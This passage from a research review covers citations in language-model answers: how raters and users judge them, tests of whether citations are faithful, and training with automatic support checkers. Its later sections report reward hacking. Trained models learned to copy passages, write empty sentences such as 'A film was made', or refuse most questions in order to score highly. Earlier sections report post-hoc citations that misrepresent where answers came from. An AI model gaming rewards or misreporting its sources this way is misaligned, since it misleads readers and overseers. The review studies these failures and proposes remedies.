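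Visitors' preferences among sources also differed from the assumptions in GopherCite's instructions. Answers tended to do a little better when they cited technical sites, blogs and social media, and a little worse when they cited Wikipedia. Miroyan and colleagues suggest that Wikipedia articles are often too broad, or not recent enough for questions about current events.

A reward model trained on these votes would fit nearly the same formula, so it could reward an irrelevant link almost as much as a supporting one. A model trained with it would then earn little extra reward for supporting links, which take more effort to find. This is a prediction, since Miroyan and colleagues did not train a model on the votes. They suggest combining the votes with objective measures, such as whether the citations match the claims.

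### Random links and reported trust

Search Arena's data cannot show how people would judge the same answer with different citations. Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) tested this more directly in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* by randomly assigning the citations people saw.

The 303 participants, recruited through Prolific, an online service that finds people for research, each asked ten questions of their own. ChatGPT answered in at most three sentences. Each answer came with no links, one link or five, depending on the participant's group, and participants rated their trust in it from 1 to 10. Of the 197 people who saw links, 110 received relevant ones and 87 received links chosen at random from other participants' questions.

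"Relevant" is a generous description of these citations, which the software found by searching Google for the text of ChatGPT's finished answer and taking the top results. The researchers did not check whether the pages supported the answers. None of the citations was faithful, since ChatGPT wrote the answers without access to the pages.

Average trust was 7.73 without links, 8.10 with one link and 8.17 with five. Both increases over no links were statistically significant but small, less than a fifth of the standard deviation of the ratings. The difference between one link and five was not significant.

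Ding and colleagues state in their abstract that trust increased even when the citations were random, but their results are less clear. In a regression that adjusts for age, education and other characteristics, citations raised trust by 0.394 points, and making them random reduced that gain by 0.268. Answers with random citations therefore scored about 0.13 points higher than answers with none. The paper doesn't report a test of this difference, but a rough calculation from the published averages and spreads gives a standard error of about 0.11, so the true effect could easily be zero. The analysis also treats every rating as independent although each person gave ten, which probably makes all the results look more certain than they are.

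The experiment gives reasonable evidence that links raise trust, and that irrelevant links raise it less than relevant ones. It is uncertain whether random links raise trust at all. On average, participants reacted to relevance, which is some evidence that people don't ignore it completely.

Participants could check a citation by holding the mouse over it to see the web address. They did this for only 193 of the 1,976 answers with links, or about 10%, though 83 of the 197 people did it at least once. Checking was associated with lower trust. Seeing the address may have made people doubtful, or doubtful people may have been more likely to look. The experiment cannot distinguish these explanations because participants chose when to check.

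When people checked random links, their average trust was 7.55, not significantly different from the 7.73 for answers without links. Participants who found an unrelated link seemed to trust the next few answers about as much as before.

Ding and colleagues did not check whether ChatGPT's answers were true. If most were, trusting them more was not a mistake. Links might raise trust in false answers just as much, which would be worrying, but the experiment did not test this.

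### Which judgements can change a model

Findings about one group of judges do not automatically apply to another, and only some of these judgements are of a kind that developers train on:

| Who judged | Their task | Time and evidence | Bearing on training |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT's and GopherCite's raters | Compare answers, following instructions about support | Quotes on screen; about ten minutes per comparison for WebGPT | Direct: their choices trained the reward models |
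| Wen and colleagues' raters | Decide whether the model chose the right option | The whole passage, for three minutes | Indirect: they evaluated models that had learned from other people's judgements |
| Search Arena's visitors | Choose the better answer to their own question | Links, with no instructions about checking them | Possible: a developer could train on the votes |
| Ding and colleagues' participants | Rate their trust in an answer | Up to five links, which few people checked | None: the ratings measure trust among readers |

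Raters with clear instructions can tell a supporting quote from an irrelevant one. GopherCite's raters rejected nearly all the correct answers paired with random sentences. Search Arena's visitors, by contrast, favoured supporting and irrelevant citations almost equally. The studies differ in too many ways for a strict comparison, but much of the gap is probably because GopherCite's raters were told to check support and were given quotes short enough to read.

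Even careful raters can be misled by evidence that supports a false claim. The misleading quotations in Wen and colleagues' experiment resemble the cherry-picking that Nakano and colleagues warned about. The time limit in Wen and colleagues' experiment made the quotations harder to catch, but more time would not have helped WebGPT's raters, who saw only the passages the model chose.

The distinction between raters and users also matters for products that learn from their users. Chandna and colleagues say that optimising for user feedback has already led deployed systems to mislead people, and that feedback from paid annotators differs in important ways. Users who press a thumbs-up button have usually not opened the sources. If a company trains on these clicks, the reader habits that Ding and colleagues observed would then matter for training.

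### Showing raters evidence without a verdict

If raters lack the time to find evidence, a model could find it for them. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues tested this at Google DeepMind in *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), using 1,918 sentences from answers by Gemini, Google's language model. Their AI fact-checker split each sentence into claims, searched the web, selected quotes, reasoned about them and gave a verdict. It ran 50 times per sentence, taking the most common verdict as its answer and the share of runs that agreed as its confidence.

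The team measured accuracy against labels from high-quality human raters. The labels combine factuality and support, because an "unsupported" or "disputed" sentence counts as inaccurate.

| Who judged the sentences | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One person, on average | 75.1% |
| Majority of several people | 80.6% |
| The AI fact-checker | 87.7% |
| The AI, with people judging its 280 least confident cases | 89.3% |
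| The same, with people seeing the evidence the AI had found | 91.3% |

The people the team recruited through Prolific had no special skill at checking facts. On the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, they were still right 71.3% of the time, compared with 60.5% for the AI. Showing them the AI's evidence raised accuracy on the full set by another two points, or about 38 sentences, which would be a large gain if all of it came from those 280.

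Jain and colleagues compared ten forms of AI assistance for raters, each with a different combination of search results, selected quotes, reasoning, verdicts and confidence scores. When raters saw the AI's verdict and confidence, they relied on it too much and repeated its mistakes. Search results and quotes alone helped raters when the AI was right and didn't hurt them when it was wrong.

However, as raters improved with practice, even the evidence stopped helping, and assistance that steered them towards a verdict made them less accurate. A developer who employs the same raters for months would therefore have to keep testing whether the assistance still works.

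In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) studied how people use evidence when it is easy to reach. They gave 208 crowdworkers eight claims each from fact-checking websites, with an AI's verdict and its level of certainty. Some also saw an explanation of the verdict, and others an explanation of why the AI was uncertain. Everyone could click to reveal the two documents the AI had used. Participants had five minutes per claim to decide whether to use the AI's verdict or call for more research.

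Participants overwhelmingly named the documents as the most useful information, whether the AI was right or wrong. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), which appears to report further results from this experiment, 64% of participants opened both documents for every claim, and only three people opened none. They checked sources far more than the participants in Ding and colleagues' study, and more than those in an earlier question-answering experiment described by Warren and colleagues, who clicked on a source only 22 to 28% of the time. Having the text in the same window probably encouraged checking, as did the task, which was to decide whether to rely on the AI.

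Seeing an explanation from the AI made participants open the documents less often, though they went back to them when the explanation seemed weak. Participants tended to use the explanations if they trusted the AI more and the documents if they trusted it less.

Explanations did not increase over-reliance in this experiment, which seems to conflict with Jain and colleagues' results. But all participants saw the AI's verdict and certainty, so the experiment measured the effect of adding an explanation to a verdict. Jain and colleagues also tested raters who saw no verdict.

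Warren and colleagues hid where the documents came from so that familiar names would not sway participants. Participants still tried to work out how reliable the sources were.

Neither Jain and colleagues nor Warren and colleagues trained a model on the judgements they collected. Better evidence made raters more accurate in the DeepMind experiment, at least for a while, but it would take a further experiment to find out whether a model trained on their ratings would give truer answers.

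## Whether a citation shows where the answer came from

A quotation can give readers good reason to believe an answer without explaining how the model arrived at it. Menick and colleagues acknowledged this limit of GopherCite's quotes and left faithful explanations to other work.

Worledge, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models*, call a source corroborative if it supports the answer and contributive if it helped to produce it. Readers can check an answer with corroborative sources alone, but if the answer is wrong, those sources do little to help a developer find out why the model gave it.

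### Planted words

Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2025), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in Retrieval Augmented Generation Attributions*, tried to detect when a model adds citations after the fact. They call a citation faithful if the model retrieved the document and the document both supports the claim and causally influenced it. This is narrower than the sense of citation faithfulness used so far, which doesn't require support. They call the opposite post-rationalisation, in which a model answers from what it learned in training and then looks for a document that fits.

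A correct citation looks the same whether or not the model took its answer from the cited document, but a wrong one can show that the answer came from somewhere else. If a model says that Berlin is Germany's capital and cites a document that only praises the city's nightlife, that document could not have supplied the answer.

Wallat and colleagues tried to get a model to cite documents like the nightlife one. They used 1,444 questions from Natural Questions and Command-R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere trained to answer from retrieved documents.

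1. The model reads a question and five Wikipedia passages, then writes an answer with citations. In one example, it answers that Carl Weathers played Apollo Creed in the Rocky films, and cites two passages.
2. The researchers copy the cited words, here only "Carl Weathers", to the end of a passage that the model did not cite for them. In this example it was a passage about Richard Nixon's 1974 State of the Union address.
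3. The model answers again with the altered passage among its documents.
4. If the model repeats its original statement, the researchers check whether it now cites the altered passage.

| Passage that received the extra words | Model repeated its statement | Model then cited the altered passage |
|---|---|---|
| Random passage | 936 of 1,344 | 116 (12%) |
| Passage the model had judged relevant but not cited | 476 of 702 | 273 (57%) |
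| Passage the model had cited for something else | 525 of 829 | 290 (55%) |

The paper's abstract reports that up to 57% of citations lack faithfulness. That figure is the share of planted passages that the model cited, 273 out of 476, in the condition where it cited them most often. The abstract's wording suggests a share of the model's ordinary citations, but the experiment did not estimate how many of those are post-rationalised.

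It is also hard to tell from these citations where the answers came from. In the *Rocky* example, the model cited the Nixon passage in addition to the two original ones. It may have taken the answer from those two and then added the third citation because the words matched. The third citation would then be careless, but the answer would still have come from the documents. Most of the planted citations also point to passages that don't support the claim, as when a speech by Nixon is cited for a claim about *Rocky*. A careful support check would catch these, but it would miss a correct citation to a page the model never used, which is more worrying. When the altered passage is about the right topic, a few extra words may look like real evidence, which could explain much of the difference between 12% and 57%.

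Wallat and colleagues added a control that was missing from the first version of their paper, *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024). In each of the 273 cases, they gave the model only the altered passage. The model reproduced its statement in 57 cases (21%), compared with 111 (41%) when it had only the passages it originally cited. They conclude that most altered passages did not contain the claim.

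The same result is some evidence against the theory that the model was answering from memory. If it had been, it should often have been able to give the answer with the altered passage alone, and it usually did not. But Command-R+ may tend not to answer when its documents look useless, and its wording varies so much that it repeated the statement less than half the time even when given its own sources. The control therefore doesn't settle whether the model was answering from memory.

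Another complication is that Cohere's procedure has the model write its answer once without citations and then again with them, so a system that works differently might cite differently. Wallat and colleagues acknowledge that their study is small and assumes that an extra document does not change how the model produces its answer.

### Changing the facts on the page

A more direct test is to change the fact in the retrieved passages and see whether the answer changes. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, ran this test on five sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 and one Llama model, all with 14 billion parameters or fewer. They looked for a number, usually a year, that appeared in both the answer and the passages, replaced it with a false number throughout the passages, and asked the question again.

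When the passages dated the first iPhone to 1967, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model answered June 29, 1967, so it had evidently used them. When the passages dated *Smokey and the Bandit* to 1952, the model cited three of them but still gave the correct year, 1977.

By this measure, the share of claims that came from memory was lowest in the smallest Qwen model, at 1.2%, and rose to 13.3% in the largest. It was highest, at 15.7%, in Llama-3.1-8B, which is smaller than the largest Qwen. The four models above 1.5 billion parameters attached citations to 89–100% of their claims from memory, about as often as to their other claims, so readers could not have spotted the claims from memory by looking for missing citations.

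Abbas and colleagues got much higher rates at first because they had edited the passages but not their titles, so a model could still get the correct year from a title such as "2016 Summer Olympics". After they edited the titles and excluded questions that contained the number, the rate for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model fell from 18.7% to 8.2%.

The rate also depends on how implausible the false number is. For the same model, it was 4.6% when the year was off by two to five years and 16.3% when it was off by 120 to 200. It is reasonable for a model not to date a modern film to the nineteenth century. Abbas and colleagues accept that they are partly measuring resistance to contradictory evidence, and they regard the smallest changes as the fairest test. Even those changes create a conflict between the page and the model's memory, which usually agree in normal use.

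### Tracing citations inside a model

van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, argue that no test of inputs and outputs can establish faithfulness, and that researchers have to examine the model's internal computation. They studied Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on simple questions such as the capital of Uganda. The model answered each question twice, once with a relevant document ("Kampala is the capital of Uganda") and once with an unrelated sentence of the same form. After the answer, it could either open a bracket to begin a citation or end the sentence with a full stop.

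The researchers copied internal values from one run into the other, a technique called activation patching, and measured how far this moved the model towards citing:

$$\text{score} = \frac{d_{\text{patched}} - d_{\text{unrelated}}}{d_{\text{relevant}} - d_{\text{unrelated}}}$$

Here *d* is the model's preference for the bracket over the full stop. If *d* is 4 with the relevant document, −2 with the unrelated one and 1 after patching, the score is 3/6, so the copied values account for half the difference.

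Copying the values at the word "Uganda" in the question was enough to restore or break the citation, even though the question was identical in both runs. The model seems to mark a name in the question if the document also contains it, and to cite partly on that basis. The values at the answer, "Kampala", mattered less than van Dort and Heuss had expected. When they made the components that promote citing 20% stronger, they recovered more than 90% of missing citations, with almost no effect on the answers. Citing and answering therefore seem to be partly separate processes in this model.

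Name-matching may explain the model's citations less well than the experiment suggests. The unrelated sentences were about other subjects, so matching names was enough to identify the relevant document. A document that mentions Uganda but not its capital would be a harder test of whether the model cites on the name alone. The result also comes from a single small model.

### Removing the cited passage

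Another approach is to remove the cited text and measure how much less likely the model becomes to write the same statement. Chuang, Cohen-Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SelfCite*, turned this into a reward that needs no raters. Let *r* be the statement, *C* all the documents, *E* the cited sentences, and *C* \ *E* everything else. The reward adds two quantities:

$$\text{drop} = \log p(r \mid C) - \log p(r \mid C \setminus E)$$

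$$\text{hold} = \log p(r \mid E) - \log p(r \mid C)$$

The drop is large if the model needed the cited sentences. The hold is close to zero or positive if those sentences are enough on their own. When the two are added, the terms with all the documents cancel:

$$\text{reward} = \log p(r \mid E) - \log p(r \mid C \setminus E)$$

Suppose a model writes that Saturn has 293 confirmed moons and cites one sentence. The probabilities below are invented. Real probabilities for whole sentences are much smaller, but the arithmetic, which uses natural logarithms, is the same.

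| Situation | All documents | Without the cited sentence | Cited sentence only | Drop | Hold | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the cited sentence gives the number | 0.60 | 0.06 | 0.48 | 2.30 | −0.22 | 2.08 |
| The model also remembers the number | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.05 |
| Another page also gives the number | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.18 | −0.22 | −0.04 |

The first citation gets a high reward, as it should. In the last two rows, the reward is close to zero because the number was also available elsewhere, even though the model may have read and copied the cited sentence. *ContextCite* (2024), which introduced a related removal method, lists redundant sources and facts the model already knows among its limitations.

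Chuang and colleagues started from a version of Llama-3.1-8B that other researchers had trained to cite individual sentences in long documents. The model generated ten possible citations for each statement, and Chuang's team kept the one with the highest reward. They then used 2,000 pairs of original and improved answers to train the model to prefer the improved citations.

GPT-4o judged whether the cited sentences supported each statement and whether any were irrelevant, and these judgments were combined into an F1 score out of 100. The score rose from 73.8 to 77.5 with best-of-10 sampling, to 77.9 with training, and to 79.1 with both. The answers were about as correct after training as before (69.8 against 69.6). Best-of-10 sampling changes only the citations, so it could not have made the answers truer.

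Longer citations also tend to earn a higher reward, because removing them leaves the model with less text to work from and keeping them gives it more. In one test, training without a safeguard against this nearly doubled the length of citations and cut precision, the share of cited text that was relevant, from 77.9% to 62.9%. Chuang and colleagues prevented this by adding random nearby sentences to the shorter citations in the training pairs, so that length no longer distinguished the better citation.

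They say that citations should point to the text the model actually used, and they designed their reward with that in mind. But the F1 score measures how well the cited sentences support the answer. The improvement shows that a removal signal can teach a model to choose better supporting sentences. Whether it also teaches the model to cite the text it used remains untested.

Abbas and colleagues give some reason to doubt that effect. They tested whether removal scores could identify the claims that their editing test had traced to memory. Given one claim from memory and one from the documents, the score from removing passages one at a time picked out the claim from memory 54 to 67% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The two tests can disagree when a model already knows a fact and also reads it in the documents. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen could produce the right number without any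 documents for 220 claims, but it followed the edited passages in 191 of them. Removing a passage would often make little difference to such claims, because the model could supply the number from memory, but the edits show that the passages determined the answers.

Abbas and colleagues got their best signal by comparing the model's predictions with and without the documents, looking only at the disputed number. This signal picked out the right claim about 79% of the time on average. They still judged it too inaccurate for a product, because claims from memory were so rare that most warnings would have been false alarms.

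### Citing during and after writing

If developers want faithful citations, it seems sensible to have the model cite as it writes. In *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation*, Saxena, Padia and colleagues (2025) compared this with adding citations to a finished draft, using four methods of each kind, nearly all on Llama-3.1-8B. They measured coverage, the share of the reference citations that appeared in the answer, and citation correctness, which combines precision and recall against the same references. These are the main results they report:

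| Question set | While writing: coverage, correctness | Afterwards: coverage, correctness |
|---|---|---|
| ALCE (open questions) | 37%, 21% | 75%, 42% |
| LongBench-Cite (long documents) | 65%, 12% | 78%, 12% |
| REASONS (scientific papers) | 97%, 27% | 99%, 26% |
| FEVER (claims to verify) | 27%, 94% | 74%, 75% |

Adding citations after writing the answer usually found more of the expected sources, but citing while writing was more precise on FEVER. Retrieval mattered more than the timing of citations, raising correctness on FEVER from 27% to 77% for models that cite while writing.

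The FEVER figures are puzzling, though. A combined score of 94% requires a recall of at least 89%, but the paper reports coverage of 27%, and it defines coverage in almost the same way as recall.

Two expert annotators found that the sources supported every claim in 78% of answers with citations added afterwards and 69% of answers with citations written alongside the text. Saxena and colleagues call this measure "answer correctness" and recommend adding citations afterwards in high-stakes uses because of its "higher factuality". But the annotators checked only for support, so the evidence does not fully justify the recommendation. The study also did not test whether the models had used the sources they cited.

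Wallat and colleagues say that citations added after an answer is written are unfaithful by design, because a separate search finds them. That is true of a plain search for matching pages, but *C²-Cite* (2026) describes other methods that add citations to a finished answer by examining the model's internal signals, such as its attention to each document. These methods are at least meant to recover what influenced the answer. Citing in the same pass as answering is little guarantee that a claim came from the quoted text, since GopherCite works this way and writes its claim before choosing a quote.

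### Right answers with incomplete citations

A poor citation score can also have two different causes. In *Citation Failure*, Buchmann and Gurevych (2025) give the example of a question about when a coup took place in the capital of the Democratic Republic of the Congo. One document says that Kinshasa is the capital, and another reports a coup there on 28 March 2004. They call it response failure if the model answers "1960", which no citation can support, and citation failure if it gives the right date but does not cite the document about the capital, so that the reader cannot fully check the answer.

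Researchers tested 18 models on questions with known answers and known evidence, and scored citations separately for the questions each model got right. When only one document was relevant, models with more than 3 billion parameters cited it nearly every time. Questions that required several documents were harder. On one such set, MuSiQue, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 answered 69% of questions correctly. It cited 80% of the necessary documents across all questions and 87% on those it got right. The open model Qwen3-32B cited 63% across all questions and 76% on those it got right. With a single score, some errors in answering would have been counted as errors in citing.

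Models usually cited the document that contained the answer word for word, but more often left out documents from earlier steps in the reasoning. In the Congo example, a model might omit the page about Kinshasa because it already had the capital in memory. Wallat and colleagues would approve of this omission, since they think a claim from memory should have no citation, or one that says "model memory". Buchmann and Gurevych count it as a failure, because they want models to cite relevant documents even for facts already in memory.

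However, prior knowledge does not seem to explain most of the omissions. On MuSiQue, models cited more completely when the relevant information had probably been in their training data, which is the opposite of what Buchmann and Gurevych had expected.

*ProvenAI* (2026) extends this separation by scoring independently whether the answer is correct, whether the citations match the expected sources, and whether removing a document changes the answer or its citations.

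### Is a checkable source enough?

The case for settling for checkable sources is that where a claim came from does not affect whether it is true. A doctor who remembers the right dose and then finds a reference for it helps the patient as much as one who looked it up first. If a reliable page fully supports the answer, a reader who opens it has good grounds to believe the answer, however the model produced it. Developers can also measure whether a source supports an answer much more easily than whether it influenced the answer.

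Wallat and colleagues reply that many readers cannot do this checking. Medical and legal documents are hard to interpret, so people judge an answer partly by the reputation of its source. That works if the source determined the answer. If the model answered from memory, the answer's reliability depends on the model, and readers are wrong to judge it by the source's reputation. A model that searches for support after answering may also cherry-pick its evidence, a risk that Nakano and colleagues warned about.

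An unfaithful citation poses little risk to readers who open the source and understand it, but more to those who only notice that a link exists. In the experiment by Ding and colleagues, people checked only about a tenth of the answers with links. But Wallat and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test how misleading citations affect trust, and the other faithfulness experiments did not measure whether readers came to believe more false answers.

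Faithfulness would not always make answers truer, either. In the editing test, the 1967 iPhone answer was faithful to its source but false, while the 1977 film date was true even though it was unfaithful. Rewarding models only for following their documents would encourage answers like the iPhone one. That would help when the document is more accurate than the model's memory, but do harm when it is less accurate.

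In about a quarter of its records, the largest Qwen model avoided this choice by reporting the conflict. It gave the number from the altered passages, stated the one it remembered and warned that the source might be wrong. Abbas and colleagues saw this only six times across the five other models. Unlike a bare citation, such an answer gives the reader both the source's number and a reason to check it.

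## Automatic support checkers as training rewards

WebGPT's raters spent about ten minutes on each of 21,548 comparisons, a total of roughly 3,600 hours. A support checker is a model that estimates whether a passage supports a sentence, which is a narrower version of the raters' job, and it works much faster. Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *Copying Is Not Grounding*, used one to score about 29,500 answers in a training run that took around three and a half hours. The drawback is that no person reads the answers as training changes them.

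### How a checker replaces a rater

The simplest version works like this:

1. The model reads a question and some retrieved passages, and writes an answer.
2. Software splits the answer into sentences.
3. The checker reads each sentence alongside the passages and gives a probability that they support it.
4. A sentence passes if its probability is at least 0.5, and the reward is the share of sentences that pass.

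If *m* of an answer's *n* sentences pass, the reward *R* is *m*/*n*. For example, if the checker gives four sentences probabilities of 0.95, 0.80, 0.55 and 0.20, three pass and the reward is 0.75.

This reward automates the second stage of the AIS test. Under AIS, a single unsupported detail makes the whole answer fail, but here only the sentence containing it fails. Like AIS, the reward doesn't measure whether the answer is true. It also doesn't measure whether the answer is useful to the person who asked, which WebGPT's raters considered in every comparison.

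Checkers also make mistakes. Pham and colleagues trained with a checker that had a balanced accuracy of 0.75 against human labels (the average of its accuracy on supported and on unsupported sentences, so guessing would score 0.5). But even a perfect checker would not fix the main problem they found.

### Separate rewards for facts and citations

Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Generate Text with Citations via Fine-grained Rewards*, were early to train a model this way. They had Llama-2-7B imitate cited answers from ChatGPT, then trained it further with three rewards:

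- For correctness, each question comes with a list of facts that a good answer should include. The model gains 0.2 points for each fact it includes and loses 0.2 for each one it leaves out.
- For citation recall, it gains 0.2 for each sentence that its cited passages support and loses 0.2 for each sentence that they don't.
- For citation precision, it gains 0.2 for each citation that helps to support its sentence and loses 0.2 for each irrelevant one.

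During reinforcement learning, the model receives each reward at the point in the text it applies to, such as the closing bracket of a citation. This worked better on nearly every measure than giving the whole answer one combined score.

Because the rewards are separate, Huang and colleagues could also turn some of them off and test how this affected the facts in the answers. They did this on the question sets ASQA, whose ambiguous questions have several right answers; QAMPARI, whose answers are lists; and ELI5. In each cell, the first figure is the share of reference facts that the answers included, and the second is the share of sentences that the cited passages supported.

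| Rewards used | ASQA | QAMPARI | ELI5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 41.3%, 49.5% | 23.1%, 16.0% | 13.6%, 41.1% |
| Citations only | 39.8%, 79.4% | 12.6%, 20.3% | 11.2%, 62.9% |
| All three | 40.2%, 77.7% | 17.5%, 20.6% | 11.9%, 61.3% |

Adding the citation rewards to the correctness reward raised support on all three datasets, but the answers included fewer of the correct facts. The loss was small on ASQA and ELI5. It was larger on QAMPARI, although the share of listed items that were correct rose from 18.1% to 20.7% as the lists got shorter.

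Part of the loss probably comes from facts that the model had learned in training but could not cite. The passages for ELI5 contained 9.1% of the reference facts, but ChatGPT's answers included 13.5%, so some must have come from its training. A citation reward penalises such facts even when they are true.

Huang and colleagues also tested their model on ExpertQA, a set of specialist questions it had not trained on. Before any training, the passages supported 19.6% of Llama-2's sentences, and an automatic fact-checker rated 82.8% of its claims as factual. After training with imitation and all three rewards, support more than tripled to 66.1%, while the factual share rose by only one point, to 83.8%. The fact-checker may not be sensitive enough to detect a small improvement, but it would probably have detected a large one.

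The researchers read 30 of the trained model's answers and sorted the citation errors by type. Their percentages correspond to 19 errors: 12 misreadings of a cited passage, six irrelevant citations and one mixed-up passage number. They also noticed that training had made the wording of the answers more like that of the passages.

### Why copying raises the reward

A model can avoid misreading a passage by repeating it. Pham and colleagues call a sentence copied if at least half of its words fall within runs of five or more words that also appear in the passages, and authored otherwise.

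Copied sentences rarely fail the support test. When Qwen3.5-9B answered ASQA questions before any of this training, the checker rejected 15.3% of its authored sentences and 4.2% of its copied ones. Human annotators found the same pattern in RAGTruth, a collection of model answers, where they marked errors in 12.2% of authored sentences and 1.9% of copied ones. So the checker's passes on copied sentences are mostly correct.

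The effect on the reward follows from simple counting. Suppose an answer has *n* sentences, of which *n_c* are copied and *n_a* authored. Let *s_c* be the share of the copied sentences that pass, and *s_a* the share of the authored ones. The reward is the number of passing sentences divided by the total:

$$R = \frac{n_c s_c + n_a s_a}{n}$$

Writing ρ for the copied share *n_c*/*n*, so that the authored share is 1 − ρ, gives:

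$$R = \rho s_c + (1-\rho) s_a = s_a + \rho\,(s_c - s_a)$$

If copied sentences pass more often than authored ones, the reward rises in a straight line with the share of copied sentences.

If a model's own sentences pass 80% of the time and its copied sentences pass 98% of the time, copying 39% of its sentences gives it a reward of 0.80 + 0.39 × 0.18, or 0.87. Copying 73% raises the reward to 0.93, although the sentences it writes itself are no more reliable. To reach 0.93 without copying more, the model would have to raise the pass rate of its own sentences from 80% to 90%, halving their errors, which is far harder to learn than copying.

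Best-of-*n* sampling has the same bias. When Pham and colleagues drew eight answers from each untrained model and kept the one with the highest reward, the share of copied text went up for every model and every question set they tried.

### What models learned from the reward

The researchers then trained Qwen3.5-9B on this reward using GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning that samples a group of answers to each question (here eight) and makes the above-average ones more likely. They prompted the model to answer in its own words. They also tried two standard defences, a penalty for drifting from the starting model and a penalty for copying text. For a fourth version, they skipped reinforcement learning and trained the model on pairs of answers to prefer the one with more support.

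These are the results on ASQA. "Empty" is the share of the model's supported authored sentences that the question alone would support, such as "The song was released" in reply to a question about a song. Exact match is the share of the reference answers that appear in the model's answer.

| Training | Reward | Words copied | Length in words | Empty | Refusals | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
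| None | 87.1 | 38.8% | 74 | 21.5% | 6.1% | 45.5 |
| Support reward | 98.9 | 72.8% | 14 | 18.1% | 0.0% | 27.6 |
| With drift penalty | 92.3 | 39.2% | 60 | 28.5% | 14.7% | 41.8 |
| With copying penalty | 92.0 | 11.8% | 37 | 67.4% | 64.5% | 20.2 |
| Preference pairs | 94.6 | 53.4% | 56 | 16.9% | 1.7% | 41.8 |

With the plain support reward, the model scored almost perfectly by quoting about a sentence and stopping. The table counts copied words, but ρ in the derivation counts copied sentences, and by that measure the change was even greater. After training, 81% of the answers contained no sentence the model had written itself, up from 15%.

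Exact match, the closest measure of correctness here, fell by 18 points. The drop probably owes more to short answers than to copying. ASQA questions have several right answers, and a 14-word answer has little room for them. Also, the model trained with preference pairs and the one trained with the drift penalty had the same exact match and similar answer lengths, although the first copied much more.

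Each penalty made the model refuse more often. The drift penalty left copying unchanged, but answers became shorter and less informative, and refusals more than doubled. Pham and colleagues set the copying penalty just high enough to cancel the advantage of copied sentences. The model trained with it stopped copying but declined most of the questions. The checker often passes a refusal because a sentence like "The provided passages do not contain the answer" contains almost no claim that it could reject. A language model reviewed the copying-penalty model's refusals across all the tests and found that the passages at least partly answered the question in 47% of cases.

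Llama-3.1-8B reached a reward of 99.8 in a different way. It copied almost nothing, and its most frequent sentences were "A film was made" and "A song was released". Its exact match score was 0.5. This is extreme overoptimisation, and any rater who read a handful of the answers would have noticed it.

### Credit for sentences the model wrote

Pham and colleagues propose a replacement called Authored-Sentence Credit (ASC), which changes two things. The first is what counts. A sentence earns nothing if it is copied, if the checker would accept it from the question alone, or if the passages don't support it. Otherwise its credit depends on the checker's probability *p*:

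$$\text{credit} = 1 - \frac{\ln p}{\ln 0.5}$$

A sentence that barely passes, with a probability of 0.6, earns 0.26. One with a probability of 0.9 earns 0.85, and certainty earns 1.

The second change is that ASC compares each sentence with all the sentences in the group of answers. GRPO instead gives every sentence the score of the answer it appears in, so a copied sentence in a high-scoring answer becomes more likely along with everything around it. Among the sentences whose probability GRPO would have changed at the start of training, it would have made 72% of the copied ones more likely, nearly the same share as the 75.5% for authored ones that had real support.

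An example adapted from the paper shows the difference, assuming that every supported authored sentence earns full credit. Answer A has two supported authored sentences and one copied sentence, so its support reward is 1. Answer B also has two supported authored sentences, but its third sentence is unsupported, so its reward is 2/3. Each method subtracts the average and divides by the standard deviation.

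| Sentence | GRPO | ASC |
|---|---|---|
| A, authored and supported (two) | +1 | +0.71 |
| A, copied | +1 | −1.41 |
| B, authored and supported (two) | −1 | +0.71 |
| B, unsupported | −1 | −1.41 |

GRPO would teach the model to write fewer sentences like B's two good ones. ASC treats them exactly like A's.

The team tested four models of up to 9 billion parameters on five question sets, three of which were not used in training. An independent language model, Gemma, judged whether the passages supported each authored sentence. The table gives averages for Qwen3.5-9B, except for exact match, which covers only ASQA. "Sentence reward" is a simpler version that scores each sentence for support, much as Huang and colleagues did, but omits the tests for copied and empty sentences.

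| Training | Authored sentences without support | Supported authored sentences per answer | Refusals | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.7% | 2.2 | 4.9% | 45.5 |
| With drift penalty | 3.9% | 2.0 | 23.3% | 41.8 |
| With copying penalty | 0.9% | 1.2 | 79.7% | 20.2 |
| Sentence reward | 3.1% | 2.2 | 11.8% | 44.2 |
| ASC | 2.9% | 3.0 | 0.2% | 44.9 |

Across all 20 combinations of model and question set, ASC cut the error rate of authored sentences by a median of 38% and increased the number of supported ones by a median of 46%. Training with the sentence reward increased copying in every combination, so finer-grained scoring alone does not prevent copying. Training Qwen3.5-9B with ASC but without the copying test also increased its copying.

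ASC optimises almost exactly the quantities in the middle columns, so it should do well on them, but other measures are more independent. The unsupported share of the whole answer, including copied sentences, fell in 18 of the 20 combinations. Two annotators also checked one authored sentence from each version of Llama-3.1-8B for 250 ELI5 questions, without knowing which model had written it. They found 83 unsupported sentences before training and 62 after, a fall of 25%. The fall measured with Gemma for that model and question set was 38%, so the automatic figures may somewhat overstate the improvement.

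The answers did not become more correct by the available measures. Exact-match scores for all four models stayed within about a point of the untrained versions' scores, and coverage of the key points in reference answers rose only from 45.0% to 46.8%. Two language models that compared whole answers rated ASC's about the same as the originals. Human annotators preferred ASC's answer in 22 of 75 pairs and the original in 12, and tied the rest, but that difference could easily be due to chance. ASC did improve support without the damage that the other rewards caused.

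ASC gives no credit for a refusal, so the model learns to answer nearly everything, including questions that the passages don't answer. On 181 questions that the untrained model had rightly declined, Gemma usually picked the refusal over the trained model's answer. The copying test checks only for matching words, so it counts a close paraphrase as authored, although ASC's models wrote fewer near-copies than the untrained ones in 17 of the 20 combinations. ASC would also give full credit to a fluent paraphrase of a bad source.

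### Copying as a safeguard

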